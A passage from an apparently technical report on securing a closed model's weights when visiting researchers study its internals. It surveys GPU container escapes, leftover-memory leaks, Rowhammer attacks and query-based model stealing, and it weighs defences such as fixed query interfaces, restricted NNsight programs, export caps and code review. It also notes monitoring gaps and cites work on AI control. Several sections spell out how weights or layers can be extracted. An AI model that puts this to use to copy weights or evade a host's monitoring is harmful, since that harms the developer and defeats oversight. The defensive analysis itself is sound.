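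A container doesn't normally have access to a graphics processor. On NVIDIA hardware, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides that access, and part of it runs with administrator rights while the container starts. In 2024, the cloud-security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, publicly listed as CVE-2024-0132, that allowed a container to take over the whole machine. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and the company issued another in February 2025.

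Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes another escape, which Wiz reported to NVIDIA in May 2025 and published that July. A privileged helper program in the toolkit inherited settings from the container image, the file from which a container starts. An attacker could use those settings to make the helper run their code as root, the account with full control of a machine. The attack needed only an image with three lines of build instructions. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

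The attack can work even if the machine isn't reachable from the internet, because it arrives inside the image. Wiz therefore warns about any environment where users can load images of their choice, which includes a facility that lets visitors bring their own software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in MITRE's public record of the flaw, but that entry dates from 18 July 2025, the day after Wiz published.

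Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong barrier and that nobody should rely on them alone. Wiz sells cloud-security products, so this conclusion suits its business, but repeated container escapes through one component in less than a year are good evidence for it.

A container escape may show up as a root process that nobody at the host started, a file written outside the container's folders, or an image from an unfamiliar source. An attacker with root can delete these traces, so the machine has to send its logs elsewhere as it produces them.

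### How GPU kernels reach device memory

GPU kernels do almost all of a language model's computation. Standard libraries supply kernels for common operations such as matrix multiplication. Researchers write their own when no library offers the operation, or when storing an intermediate result would take too much time or memory. The visitors in the attention project wrote theirs because the attention patterns are too large to store.

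*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA hardware keeps users apart. A visitor's program asks NVIDIA's software library to run a GPU kernel, and the library passes the request to the driver, a privileged program inside the operating-system kernel. The driver reserves space in device memory, the GPU's own memory, which holds the weights while the model runs. It also builds page tables, which translate the addresses a GPU kernel uses into physical locations. The GPU checks every access against these tables, so a GPU kernel can read only the memory its process's tables cover.

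GPU page tables keep processes from reading one another's memory. But if the visitors launch their GPU kernel from the process that loaded the model, that process's page tables include the weights, so the kernel can read all of them. For the attention project, the host could keep the model in one process and run the visitors' kernel from another, sharing only the numbers that the statistics require. This would take engineering work and probably slow the code down.

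Once the processes are separate, the safety of the weights depends on the graphics processor (GPU) and its driver. Lin and colleagues mention that processes can share a GPU by taking turns, or through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which can run GPU kernels from different users at the same time. Ordinary system logs show that a process started GPU work and how much memory it reserved, but not which addresses the GPU kernel read.

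### Data left behind in memory

When a GPU kernel finishes, its data may remain in memory until something overwrites it. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that on some GPUs, another user's GPU kernel could read this data, even from a different container. The flaw concerns local memory, a small, fast store that GPU kernels use for intermediate work. In the demonstration, one user ran a chat model with seven billion weights on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, while a second user's GPU kernel collected about 5.5 MB of leftover data each time it ran. This came to about 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answers closely.

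The demonstration recovered much less of the model itself. In one pass through the model, the attacker could collect about 80 MB of weights, less than 2 per cent of the total. Trail of Bits used this sample to identify which open model the victim was running, so that the rest could be downloaded. This would not work for a closed model, whose weights are not available to download, and Trail of Bits considered even the final layer's weights too large to steal in full this way. At a facility for visitors, the more immediate danger is to other visitors' prompts and results.

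Trail of Bits found the flaw on devices from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and Google confirmed it on some from Imagination. NVIDIA said its products were not affected, and CERT/CC, which coordinates disclosure of security flaws, notes that testing found no sign of it on NVIDIA devices. AMD's remedy is a setting that stops processes from running in parallel on the graphics processor and clears its registers between them. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, the setting is off by default and slows down machines on which several processes would otherwise run at once. A host with many visitors would therefore gain the most protection from the setting but also lose the most speed.

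Related flaws have continued to appear. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* describes a flaw in its Linux drivers, published in February 2025. The flaw exposed global memory, the main part of device memory, where a model's weights would sit. AMD does not believe the flaw affects products that use ROCm, its software for GPU computing. In May 2026, AMD disclosed that firmware on three of its data-centre accelerators failed to clear shared registers between virtual machines (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-0427*, 2026). An attacker would need administrator rights inside a virtual machine, which a host may well give a visitor.

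A computer's main memory can also hold leftover data. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), researchers planted marked strings in prompts to a model that ran partly on a graphics processor. One request later, they recovered nine of the sixteen strings from main memory. After two more requests, they could recover all sixteen. Clearing memory while the software ran removed much of the data, but not all of it, with little loss of speed. The tests covered prompts in consumer software, so they are only indirect evidence about weights at a research facility.

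A host is more likely to prevent an attack that reads leftover GPU memory than to notice one, because such reads hardly show in logs. Trail of Bits says that GPUs neither check for these reads while a program runs nor record them, and that the GPU code involved is often deep inside libraries.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row very rapidly, charge can leak from the rows next to it until some of their bits flip. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to touch. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

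*GPUHammer* (2025) brought the attack to graphics processors, targeting the RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The researchers made another user's model much less accurate by flipping bits in it. They could not choose exactly what to change, so the attack could ruin an experiment but not steal anything.

Several of the same researchers, based at the University of Toronto, removed that limit in 2026. The page tables that separate users are stored in device memory, so a flipped bit can alter one. In GPUBreach, a program with no special privileges corrupted an entry in its own page tables so that it could rewrite them, which gave it access to all device memory. Lin and colleagues used this access to read secret keys from NVIDIA's cryptography library and to extract a language model's weights. They also tampered with data that the driver trusted and obtained root on the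 machine, even though its IOMMU, which restricts the parts of main memory a device may use, was switched on. BleepingComputer reports in *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* that the IOMMU alone is insufficient protection.

GPUBreach worked with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra data that lets the memory repair some errors. On these cards, it uses 6.25 per cent of the memory and slows programs by up to 10 per cent. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

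Other groups published two similar attacks in 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Tom's Hardware reports that most of the 25 GDDR6 cards tested were vulnerable. Both attacks reached the machine's main memory when the IOMMU was off, though heise online's *GPUBreach* says that only GeForge led to root access. NVIDIA's standing advice was to turn on ECC, which was good advice against all the attacks published up to that point.

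In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) showed that harder hammering could defeat ECC as well. On the A6000, GPUHammer had produced 16 flips per gigabyte. GPUThor produced more than 114,000 per gigabyte on the same model, and almost 378,000 on an A5000. ECC on these cards appears to protect each group of 16 bytes separately, and with so many flips, some groups receive two or three. ECC can repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two without repairing them. Three may look like a different single-bit error, in which case the memory "repairs" the wrong bit and reports nothing unusual.

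On an A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, each of which stopped all work on the card until someone reset it. They also found one triple flip that led to root even with the IOMMU on. Double flips could also lead to root, but only with the IOMMU off, because the card shuts a program down about 10 milliseconds after it detects the error. Finding usable flips took about four days, a small part of a three-month visit, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

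The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that the attack gives root access on all four cards in the study with ECC on. The GPUThor paper shows this only for the A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the cloud provider didn't let customers turn ECC on.

For the host of a frontier model, the risk depends mostly on the kind of memory. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on those with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which data-centre processors such as NVIDIA's A100 use. A model with a trillion weights will almost certainly run on data-centre processors, so nobody has yet shown that a visitor could steal its weights this way. Lin and colleagues warn, however, that triple flips would defeat the A100's error correction too, if someone could produce them there. NVIDIA also acknowledged in a July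 2025 notice that several generations of its processors, including data-centre ones, may be susceptible.

The attack is a more practical threat to a host's cheaper machines. A host might train visitors' probes on workstation cards and keep the large processors for the model. An attacker with root access to such a machine could read several projects' stored activations, along with any login details that give access to the rest of the facility.

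Unlike leftover-memory attacks, Rowhammer leaves traces. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources among research institutions, relays NVIDIA's advice to monitor corrected and uncorrectable errors, unexpected resets and row remapping, in which the card replaces a damaged row with a spare. A sudden rise in any of these deserves investigation. But Lin and colleagues point out that triple bit flips do not trigger row remapping, and that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Unprivileged users can also read that counter, which helps an attacker find weak rows.

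### Side channels

A side channel reveals information through a program's effects on shared hardware, such as how long an operation takes. An observer might notice that their own GPU kernel slows down whenever another user's program uses the same cache. The *GPUBreach* paper lists earlier attacks on NVIDIA processors that leaked machine-learning models' parameters, including LeakyDNN (2020) and Spy in the GPU Box (2023). Those attacks mainly recovered structural details, such as the number of units in a layer, which are far less than a copy of the weights but could still help a competitor.

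Side channels can also support other attacks. GPUBreach timed memory requests when the card was nearly full to learn when the driver was creating new page tables, and used this to position its target in device memory. Side channels come from sharing hardware, so no single patch removes them, but giving each visitor a separate processor removes many of them. The attacker's program looks like an ordinary job in the logs. A host might notice very many short jobs that overlap with one user's work, or a program that keeps the card's memory almost full for no clear reason.

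### Which published flaws still work

The table gives the position in late 2026. An entry that calls for an update is safe only on machines that have received it.

| Finding | Made public | Affected | Remedy | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals | January 2024 | Some AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination processors | Updates; on AMD, also a setting | Still open on AMD cards where the setting is off |
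| CVE-2024-0132, container escape | September 2024 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit up to 1.16.1 | Version 1.16.2, then 1.17.4 to complete the repair | Closed by updating |
| CVE-2024-36353, leftover global memory | February 2025 | AMD's Linux drivers | Linux 6.10 or later, or AMD's driver update | Closed by updating |
| NVIDIAScape, container escape | July 2025 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit up to 1.17.7 | Version 1.17.8, or turning off the helper | Closed by updating |
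| GPUHammer | July 2025 | RTX A6000 | ECC | Works where ECC is off |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge | 2026 | Most GDDR6 cards tested | ECC; the IOMMU protects main memory | Work where ECC is off |
| GPUBreach | 2026 | RTX A6000 | ECC | Works where ECC is off |
| CVE-2026-0427, leftover registers | May 2026 | AMD Instinct MI210, MI300X and MI325X | Driver update | Closed by updating |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | ECC and the IOMMU together make it harder | No complete fix |

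OSG warns that a driver update alone is not enough to protect against GPUThor, because the weakness is in the hardware. The Next Web reported that the researchers planned to release their attack code on 15 November 2026. A host with any of the four cards should assume that visitors can get the code.

### What changes with many visitors

For illustration, suppose that each visitor's account has a 1 per cent chance per year of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n accounts is compromised in a year is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18 per cent for 20 accounts, 33 per cent for the example host's 40, and 87 per cent for 200. If better account security cut the chance per account to 0.1 per cent, the chance for 200 accounts would fall to 18 per cent. If visitors' scripts load the model themselves, these figures are also the chance that an intruder gets an account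 that can read the weights.

Shorter stays reduce the risk if the host closes accounts promptly. Two hundred visitors who each stay for three months add up to 50 account-years, and the chance falls to about 40 per cent. If their accounts stay open for the rest of the year, the chance rises back towards 87 per cent.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that accounts are compromised independently. Visitors from one university often log in through the same system, and several may use the same compromised package. Suppose the 200 accounts belong to ten universities with 20 visitors each, and a breach at a university exposes all 20. If each university has a 1 per cent yearly chance of a breach, the chance of at least one is just under 10 per cent. The expected number of compromised accounts is still two per year, but they are now compromised 20 at a time. An attacker with 20 accounts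 can combine their export quotas.

Code run from one account can also harm other users. Someone using a stolen login might put a malicious file in a shared folder, and a colleague who loads it would run the attacker's code under their own account. Visitors may have reasons to spy on or sabotage each other, since some will be competing to make the same discovery. One group can spoil another's results by accident, for example by leaving a steering vector active in a shared copy of the model.

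Sharing is hard to avoid because giving each of the 40 visitors a private copy of the example model would take 1,280 processors. The host will run one or a few copies, which visitors will use in turn or together. LeftoverLocals and the side-channel attacks need this kind of sharing. GPUBreach needs only permission to run code on a vulnerable card, although sharing gives the attacker more to steal.

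More visitors also bring more unusual software. If each of the 40 visitors needs five packages that nobody else uses, the host has 200 extra packages to track. One project may depend on an old version of a driver or the container toolkit, and its owners will ask the host not to update until their paper is finished. Each exception can leave a known flaw unpatched on a machine that other visitors use.

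Finally, attacks become harder to spot as the number of visitors grows. If 40 visitors each run 25 jobs a day and an alarm wrongly flags 1 per cent of jobs, the host's staff must check ten false alarms a day. With 200 visitors they must check 50, and checking each one properly may mean reading a visitor's GPU kernel.

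## Answering fixed queries instead of running code

Most of the attacks described so far start with a visitor's program running on a machine that holds the model. A host can avoid this with a fixed query interface, which accepts a set list of requests and runs no visitor code. Visitors' scripts, packages and notebook kernels stay on their own computers, and the host's software does all the work that involves the weights.

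A stolen login is much less useful to an attacker under this arrangement. On the earlier assumptions, the chance that someone breaks into at least one of the 40 accounts within a year is still 33 per cent, but the intruder can send only the requests that the visitor could. The same limit applies to an AI agent working under a visitor's name. The host also gets a better record, because every request includes the operation and its settings.

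In exchange, visitors can only do what the list allows. How much this limits them depends on which operations the host picks, and Tinker shows that a few well-chosen ones can let them do a lot.

### How Tinker divides the work

Thinking Machines released Tinker in October 2025 as a service for fine-tuning models with open weights. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), it takes over scheduling, processor allocation and the storage of checkpoints. The user writes a script that runs on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* lists four main calls:

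- `forward_backward` takes text and a loss, runs the model and adds the resulting gradients to a running total.
- `optim_step` uses the total to update the model.
- `sample` returns text from the updated model.
- `save_state` stores the result on the server.

Tinker leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA. If W has n rows and n columns, B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The default r in Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* is 32, so for a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, the add-on has 640,000 numbers, compared with 100 million in W. Because each user's changes are separate and small, the server can process several users' requests together on one copy of the model. This would help a host whose model fills 32 processors, since each extra copy would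 need another 32.

Users build their own training algorithms by calling these operations in a loop. For reinforcement learning, a script samples answers, scores them with the user's grading code, and sends them back with a number for each token that sets how strongly training should encourage or discourage that token. The grading code can be as complicated as the user likes, and it never reaches the server.

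Researchers also invent new losses, and sending a loss function to the server would mean running visitors' code there. Tinker avoids this by splitting the calculation. The server runs the model and returns the log-probability ℓ_i of each target token. The user's computer uses these to calculate the loss L and the gradients g_i = ∂L/∂ℓ_i, which measure how sensitive L is to each log-probability. It sends the g_i back, and the server runs `forward_backward` on the sum Σ g_i ℓ_i, treating each g_i as a constant. The gradient of that sum with respect to the weights θ is Σ g_i ∂ℓ_i/∂θ, which equals the gradient of L by the chain rule.

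The server therefore trains the model without receiving the loss function's code. According to Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions*, a custom loss needs an extra pass through the model, so it takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in one. It can also take up to three times as long. Fireworks AI, which uses the same programming kit, also runs custom losses on the user's machine.

A newer option weakens this separation by running custom losses on the server. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the reference for version 0.38.0, describes the server running these losses in a single pass, but does not explain what code it runs or how the service restricts that code. A host that copies Tinker should leave this option out until it knows both, because a visitor's loss that runs on the server is visitor code. RAND's warning about losses that encode a weight is less of a worry here,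 since a Tinker loss receives only log-probabilities and so cannot encode anything else.

### What stays hidden, and what doesn't

Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* makes the security case for this design. It guesses that about 90 per cent of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier developers use scripts that run on machines with access to the weights. Those researchers can copy the weights, read the architecture, and train or run the model without anyone logging it. A Tinker-style interface prevents all of this.

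Redwood Research mentions two remaining dangers. Researchers could try to hack the servers, although the author considers defending them "wildly easier" than preventing people with direct access from misusing the weights. They could also train a model to misbehave in ways the host's monitoring misses, and it is unclear whether anyone can reliably prevent this. Redwood received early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports and the use of its name in the announcement, but its argument is based on the design, which anyone can check.

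Thinking Machines lets users download the add-ons they train, and it has little reason to hide the models because their weights are public. A host with a closed model should keep the add-ons on its servers, because the dimensions of A and B reveal the size of the model's matrices. Their values can reveal more, because the gradient of the loss with respect to B is (∂L/∂y)(Ax)ᵀ, where x is the activation entering the matrix and y is the output. An add-on trained on a single short text may therefore carry information about that text's activations.

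A server that accepts only a short list of calls can still end up running visitor code. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that Meta's Llama Stack, which runs language models, accepted messages in Python's pickle format from unauthenticated senders. Loading a pickle can run code, so an attacker could take control of the server by sending a malicious message, without using any official call. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data. Oligo then found nearly identical flaws in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and in the popular open-source engines vLLM and SGLang.

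A host will probably run its model on this kind of software, so it should put its own small program between visitors and the engine. That program should check the type and size of everything in a request. The host should also block any direct connection from visitors to the engine.

### Calls for studying internals

Tinker can leave so much work to the user's computer because very little data crosses the network. The server sends back one log-probability for each target token, about 4 bytes. An activation in the example model takes 20 KB, about 5,000 times as much. If visitors processed activations on their own computers, a simple probe would mean downloading 20 GB, and the visitors would hold all of it.

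Sending activations back and forth is also slow. Petals, an open-source project that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, handles activation patching by sending activations to the user's machine, which changes them and sends them back. In tests over a connection of about 60 megabytes per second, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found this significantly slower than making the change on the server.

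A service for studying model internals should therefore store activations on the host's side and give visitors a name for each stored set to use in later requests. The table lists five calls that would cover the common methods.

| Call | The visitor sends | The server does | The visitor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Texts, a layer and token positions | Runs the model and stores the activations | The name of the stored set |
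| Steer | Texts, a layer, a direction v and a strength α | Adds αv to the activations during the run | Answers and log-probabilities |
| Patch | Two texts, a layer and a token position | Copies one activation from the first run into the second | The change in the answer's log-probability |
| Train probe | The name of a set and a label for each text | Fits w and b, then tests them on texts held back from training | Accuracy and, if the host agrees, the probe |
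| Features | Texts and the name of an autoencoder | Runs the autoencoder on the activations | The strongest features for each token |

The group building the deception probe could do most of its work this way. It would upload its labelled transcripts, record activations at a few layers and train a probe on each layer's activations. To test a probe's direction, w, it would pass w to the steering call and see whether the model's answers change. To test the probe on a model that hides a goal, the group would also need Tinker's training calls, and the recording call would have to accept the name of a fine-tuned add-on.

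Calls that return a trained probe or steering direction can leak the activations used to make it. Training a probe usually starts with its weight vector w at zero and, for each example, adds η(t − p)x to w, where x is the activation, t is the correct label, p is the probe's current estimate and η is a small step size. The finished w is therefore a weighted sum of the training activations. If a visitor trains a probe on one token of one transcript, w is a multiple of that token's activation. Requiring at least a thousand examples, say, may not prevent this, because a visitor could train two probes on sets that differ by one example and compare them. It is safer to count each exported probe or steering direction as one exported activation.

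Features raise a similar problem. The 50 strongest of 100,000 features take about 250 bytes per token, roughly 1/80 the size of the activation. But a visitor who also has the autoencoder's tables can recover an approximate activation by computing Df + d. If the host lets visitors keep an autoencoder, it should treat feature values as compressed activations.

### Restricted programs and the intervention graph

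Each call in the table covers one method, but researchers often want to combine methods or change a detail. A restricted program gives them more flexibility. The visitor writes the experiment using only operations the host has approved in advance, and the server executes them while the model runs.

The best-known system of this kind combines NNsight, a Python library, with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs NNsight experiments on large open models. A team centred on Northeastern University developed both with funding from the US National Science Foundation. A European pilot project called eDIF runs a compatible service.

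In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a researcher gives the model Llama 3.1 8B the text "The truth is the" and sets three numbers inside layer 16 to 10. The change makes the model reverse its meaning, for instance by continuing with "lie". In their original design, the experiment runs as follows:

1. On the researcher's computer, NNsight records the instructions without carrying them out.
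2. It turns them into an intervention graph, a network of values and the operations that connect them. Some links, called getters, take a value out of the model's run. Others, called setters, put a value back in.
3. NNsight writes the graph as JSON and sends it to the server.
4. The server runs the model, carries out the experiment's operations when the run reaches the right point, and returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

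The graph may not contain a loop, so an experiment cannot use a value from a late layer to change an earlier one in the same run.

This form lets a host's software compare every operation in the graph with an approved list before anything runs. NNsight can also use a PyTorch feature that works out the size of each result without computing the result, which helps users find mistakes. A host could use the same feature to calculate how many bytes an experiment would send back and reject it if the number is too high.

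The design also lets many researchers share one copy of a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast it with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that lets researchers attach arbitrary code to the model. Sharing is unsafe with Garçon, so each user needs a separate copy, which would be far too expensive for the example host. In the team's tests, the shared service was faster than loading a private copy for models with three billion parameters or more, up to the largest tested, 66 billion.

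Unlike the example host, NDIF serves models whose weights are public. It has to protect its machines, and it gives users a copy of the parameters to keep one user's experiment from disturbing another's. Copying protects an open model well, but a user who reads a copy of a closed model's weights has stolen them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their service gives no access to closed models, but argue that companies could adopt the approach while keeping their parameters secret.

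Running the graph is safer than running Python scripts because the server executes only mathematical operations whose behaviour engineers know well, never arbitrary code. But the attack surface is still much larger than that of a service that runs nothing written by visitors. NNsight supports all 217 of PyTorch's fundamental tensor operations, and the code behind many of them was written for users who had no reason to attack their own machine. A visitor could combine operations in unusual ways until one of them reads memory it shouldn't. A host could reduce this risk by approving only the few dozen operations that experiments on activations usually need, such as addition, matrix multiplication, averaging and selecting entries.

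### Current versions of NNsight send Python code

A host that relies on the 2024 paper should check which version of the software it installs. NNsight's guide for AI agents, in a copy from April 2026, describes a different mechanism from the graph. The library extracts the researcher's block of Python, which the guide describes as real PyTorch code, then compiles it and runs it in a thread alongside the model, pausing whenever the code needs a value that the model has not yet computed. According to the project page for version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, users can write "ordinary Python" and run the same block on NDIF by changing one setting.

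NNsight also sends users' functions to the NDIF server. Fiotto-Kaufman (2026), a January 2026 update labelled version 0.5.16, changed the format in which it sends them. According to the update's automated review, earlier versions sent bytecode, the compiled form of Python, and the new one sends source code so that the user's computer and the server can run different versions of Python. The update packs requests with cloudpickle, an extension of the pickle format, and adds a function that lets users send their own modules with an experiment.

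NNsight's technical documentation includes a section on a "Python Module Whitelist" for remote execution, which suggests that the server limits the modules an experiment may import. Such a list stops careless code and simple attacks, but it is weak against a determined attacker, because Python code can often reach a forbidden module through an approved one that has already imported it. The pickle format adds another risk, because unpacking a message can run code before any check on imports, unless the server's unpacking software prevents it.

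This may be a sensible trade-off for NDIF, since researchers gain loops, conditions and ordinary debugging, and the weights are public anyway. But it removes the main reason for a host with closed weights to choose restricted programs. If the server runs visitors' Python in a thread of the process that holds the model, their code shares that process's memory and can read the weights. Such a host would have to build on the original graph design, or put NNsight inside a sandbox and evaluate it as a sandbox.

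### What the answers reveal about the weights

Even if the server never runs visitors' code, its answers contain information about the weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the width of several commercial models, meaning the number of entries in each activation, and the whole final layer of two of them. They used only queries that any customer could send.

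The attack exploits the shape of the final layer. To produce the logits z, a model multiplies its last activation h by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so z = Wh. If the model's width is 2,048 and its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, z has 50,000 entries, but they are all computed from the 2,048 entries of h. Every possible z therefore lies in a space with only 2,048 dimensions.

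An attacker sends many random prompts and arranges the logits as the columns of a table Q. Then Q = WH, where H contains the unknown activations. Until the number of prompts reaches the model's width, each new column is independent of the earlier ones. After that, every new column is a combination of earlier ones, so the number of independent columns is the width. Rounding errors make these combinations inexact, so Carlini and colleagues estimated the width by finding where the singular values of Q drop suddenly. For five of the six open models they tested, the estimate was exact or off by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 dimensions.

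The same calculation gives the final layer. If Q = UΣVᵀ, then UΣ = WG, where G is an unknown square matrix with as many rows as the model's width. Some uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable, because different weights can produce identical answers.

The companies' APIs did not return complete lists of logits, but users could work them out from what OpenAI's API provided. It returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Adding a large bias B to token i pushes it into the top five with R, the token that was already most likely. The difference between the two tokens' original logits is then z_i − z_R = ℓ_i − ℓ_R − B, where z is a token's original logit and ℓ is its returned log-probability. Biasing four tokens in each query reveals their logits relative to R, and repeating this with other tokens gives the rest.

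| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the experiments, confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding log-probabilities alone would not have been enough, because Carlini and colleagues could still recover logits accurately using only the bias setting, at about four queries per logit. Finlayson and others independently discovered the same weakness.

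The stolen layer is small. If the example model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its final layer contains a billion numbers, or 0.1 per cent of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) is a later, theoretical paper on stealing models through queries. It covers hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model, and a broader family with a similar mathematical structure, so it is not evidence that anyone can extract the rest of a modern model.

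### Why a service for internals leaks more

The commercial APIs blocked this attack by restricting logit bias and log-probabilities, but a research service would make it possible again. Tinker's custom losses can request the log-probabilities of several chosen tokens at each position without logit bias, and Thinking Machines gives an example with four. Log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant for each position, which adds at most one dimension to the space they span. A visitor could therefore find a closed model's width by requesting the log-probabilities of about 10,000 tokens at each of about 10,000 positions. Requesting them four at a time would take about 25 million token positions in total.

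One defence is to cap the number of different tokens whose logits visitors may request for any one prompt. Carlini and colleagues point out that the attack needs at least as many logits per prompt as the model's width. They consider a cap awkward for a public API, because an attacker can open many accounts and the company would have to track everyone's queries. A host with 40 known visitors can track their queries fairly easily. It should set the cap at a round number such as 1,000, since a cap based on the model's width would reveal it.

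Access to activations makes the theft more exact. If a service returns both the last activation h and the logits z for the same prompts, the visitor can recover W without the unknown matrix G. With 10,000 independent prompts, H is square, and the visitor can compute W = QH⁻¹.

Activations may also help an attacker copy earlier layers. Carlini and colleagues note that older attacks could copy entire small networks that used a simple function called ReLU, and they list five reasons those attacks fail on production language models: the models accept only tokens as input, use other functions, contain components such as attention that the attacks can't handle, are far larger, and return answers with limited precision. A service that lets visitors read and write activations removes the first obstacle and possibly the last. The other three remain, but it's hard to say how much protection they give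 by themselves.

At some points inside a model, visitors who can set the input of a single weight matrix and read its output can recover the matrix with the simultaneous equations described earlier. A matrix with 10,000 columns takes only 10,001 suitable inputs. Each token in a text provides one input, so a text of 10,000 tokens and a second, very short one are enough, and the output comes to about 200 MB. This would take a few lines in NNsight, and the "truth" experiment already writes to an input of this kind. The experiment is harmless on an open model, but the same access to a closed one would let visitors copy it matrix by matrix.

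The host should therefore let visitors read and change activations only between whole layers, so that the computation between one access point and the next includes attention and other steps that are not simple multiplications. A visitor could still collect a layer's inputs and outputs and train a copy of the layer on them. It is unclear how many input-output pairs this would take for a frontier model, so the host also needs to cap the activations that each project can export.

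### What happens to the four projects

The deception probe fits the fixed calls, as long as the host includes fine-tuning.

Visitors could train the sparse autoencoder through fixed queries if the host added a training call with settings for the number of features, the penalty that keeps most of them at zero, and the learning rate. Together AI already provides something comparable for language models, and its *API Reference* lists separate web requests for computing gradients, updating a model and polling for results. Settings aren't enough for a visitor testing a new type of autoencoder, because the network itself is new. The visitor could describe that network in a restricted program made of approved operations, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include training loops among the experiments that the original NNsight supported. The 4 GB result is still large enough to hide weights in, so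 the autoencoder should stay on the server, where the visitors can keep querying it.

Neither approach would let the attention project run its own GPU kernel. The host's engineers could write a call for the statistics the visitors want. A restricted program could also calculate many statistics with standard operations, processing one head's pattern at a time, reducing its 100 MB to a few numbers and discarding the rest. The host would have to run the model in a slower mode that writes the patterns to memory. This may be acceptable for a few hundred texts, but it could make a study of a million texts impractical.

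Weight analysis is the hardest to support. The host could offer a call that returns the singular values of a named matrix, and another that measures how closely the main directions of two matrices match. Neither returns enough to rebuild a matrix. But visitors are looking for structure they can't yet describe, so each new idea may need a new call. Restricted programs don't solve this, because a program that can read weights and save results can save the weights. If the host removes every operation that could be used to copy the weights, visitors will have little left to explore with.

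### Methods that aren't on the list

A list of calls covers only the methods its designers knew about. A host that wrote one in 2022 would probably have included probes and patching but not sparse autoencoders, which became popular in language model research soon afterwards. A visitor with a new idea could test it on an open model first and then ask the host to add a call. Thinking Machines invites such suggestions and offers to add generally useful custom losses to its built-in ones.

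Fixed queries work for a method that many people want, but less well for one that a single visitor wants to try for an afternoon. If the host's engineers need a week to write, review and test each call, and each of the four projects needs five new calls, the work will take 20 engineer-weeks, while most visitors may stay only three months. Researchers will learn to propose projects that fit the available calls. Bucknall and Trager's academic interviewees had already described choosing their topics according to the access they could get.

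Each new call also has to be safe in combination with the existing ones. Returning the last activation and returning log-probabilities may each look harmless, but together they reveal the final layer. A list of 20 calls contains 190 pairs, and an attack may combine three or more calls. The host's engineers therefore have to consider what a visitor could learn by using the whole list over several months, which takes much longer than checking that a new call works as described.

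## Reviewing researchers' code before it runs

Visiting researchers whose method isn't on the host's list of queries can write a program for it, which the host can inspect before giving it access to the model. This leaves researchers most of the freedom of ordinary code, but the security of the weights then depends on reviewers noticing any code that could leak them.

In a careful procedure, the visitor submits the code, software checks it, a person reads it, a second person approves it, a build machine packages and signs it, and the host runs exactly that version.

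### Pinned packages and automatic checks

The visitor submits source code, never compiled files, with a lock file that lists every package the program needs, including the packages those packages need. For each one, the lock file gives an exact version and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the package changes. The visitor also states which layers the program reads, what it saves and how large the results should be.

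Pinning packages in this way would have stopped the PyTorch attack of December 2022 for anyone whose lock file predated it, because the attacker's package had the same name as the real one but different contents. Pinning does not protect against a package that was already malicious when the visitor pinned it, and it keeps known flaws in place until someone updates the lock file.

Software then checks the program without running it. A recent example comes from AutoResearchClaw, a system in which AI agents plan and run machine-learning experiments. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, describe four checks on the Python code that the agents write:

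1. The system parses the code, which turns the text into a tree of statements and function calls, and rejects anything that isn't valid Python.
2. It searches the tree for banned functions, such as `os.system`, which starts another program, and `eval`, which runs text as code.
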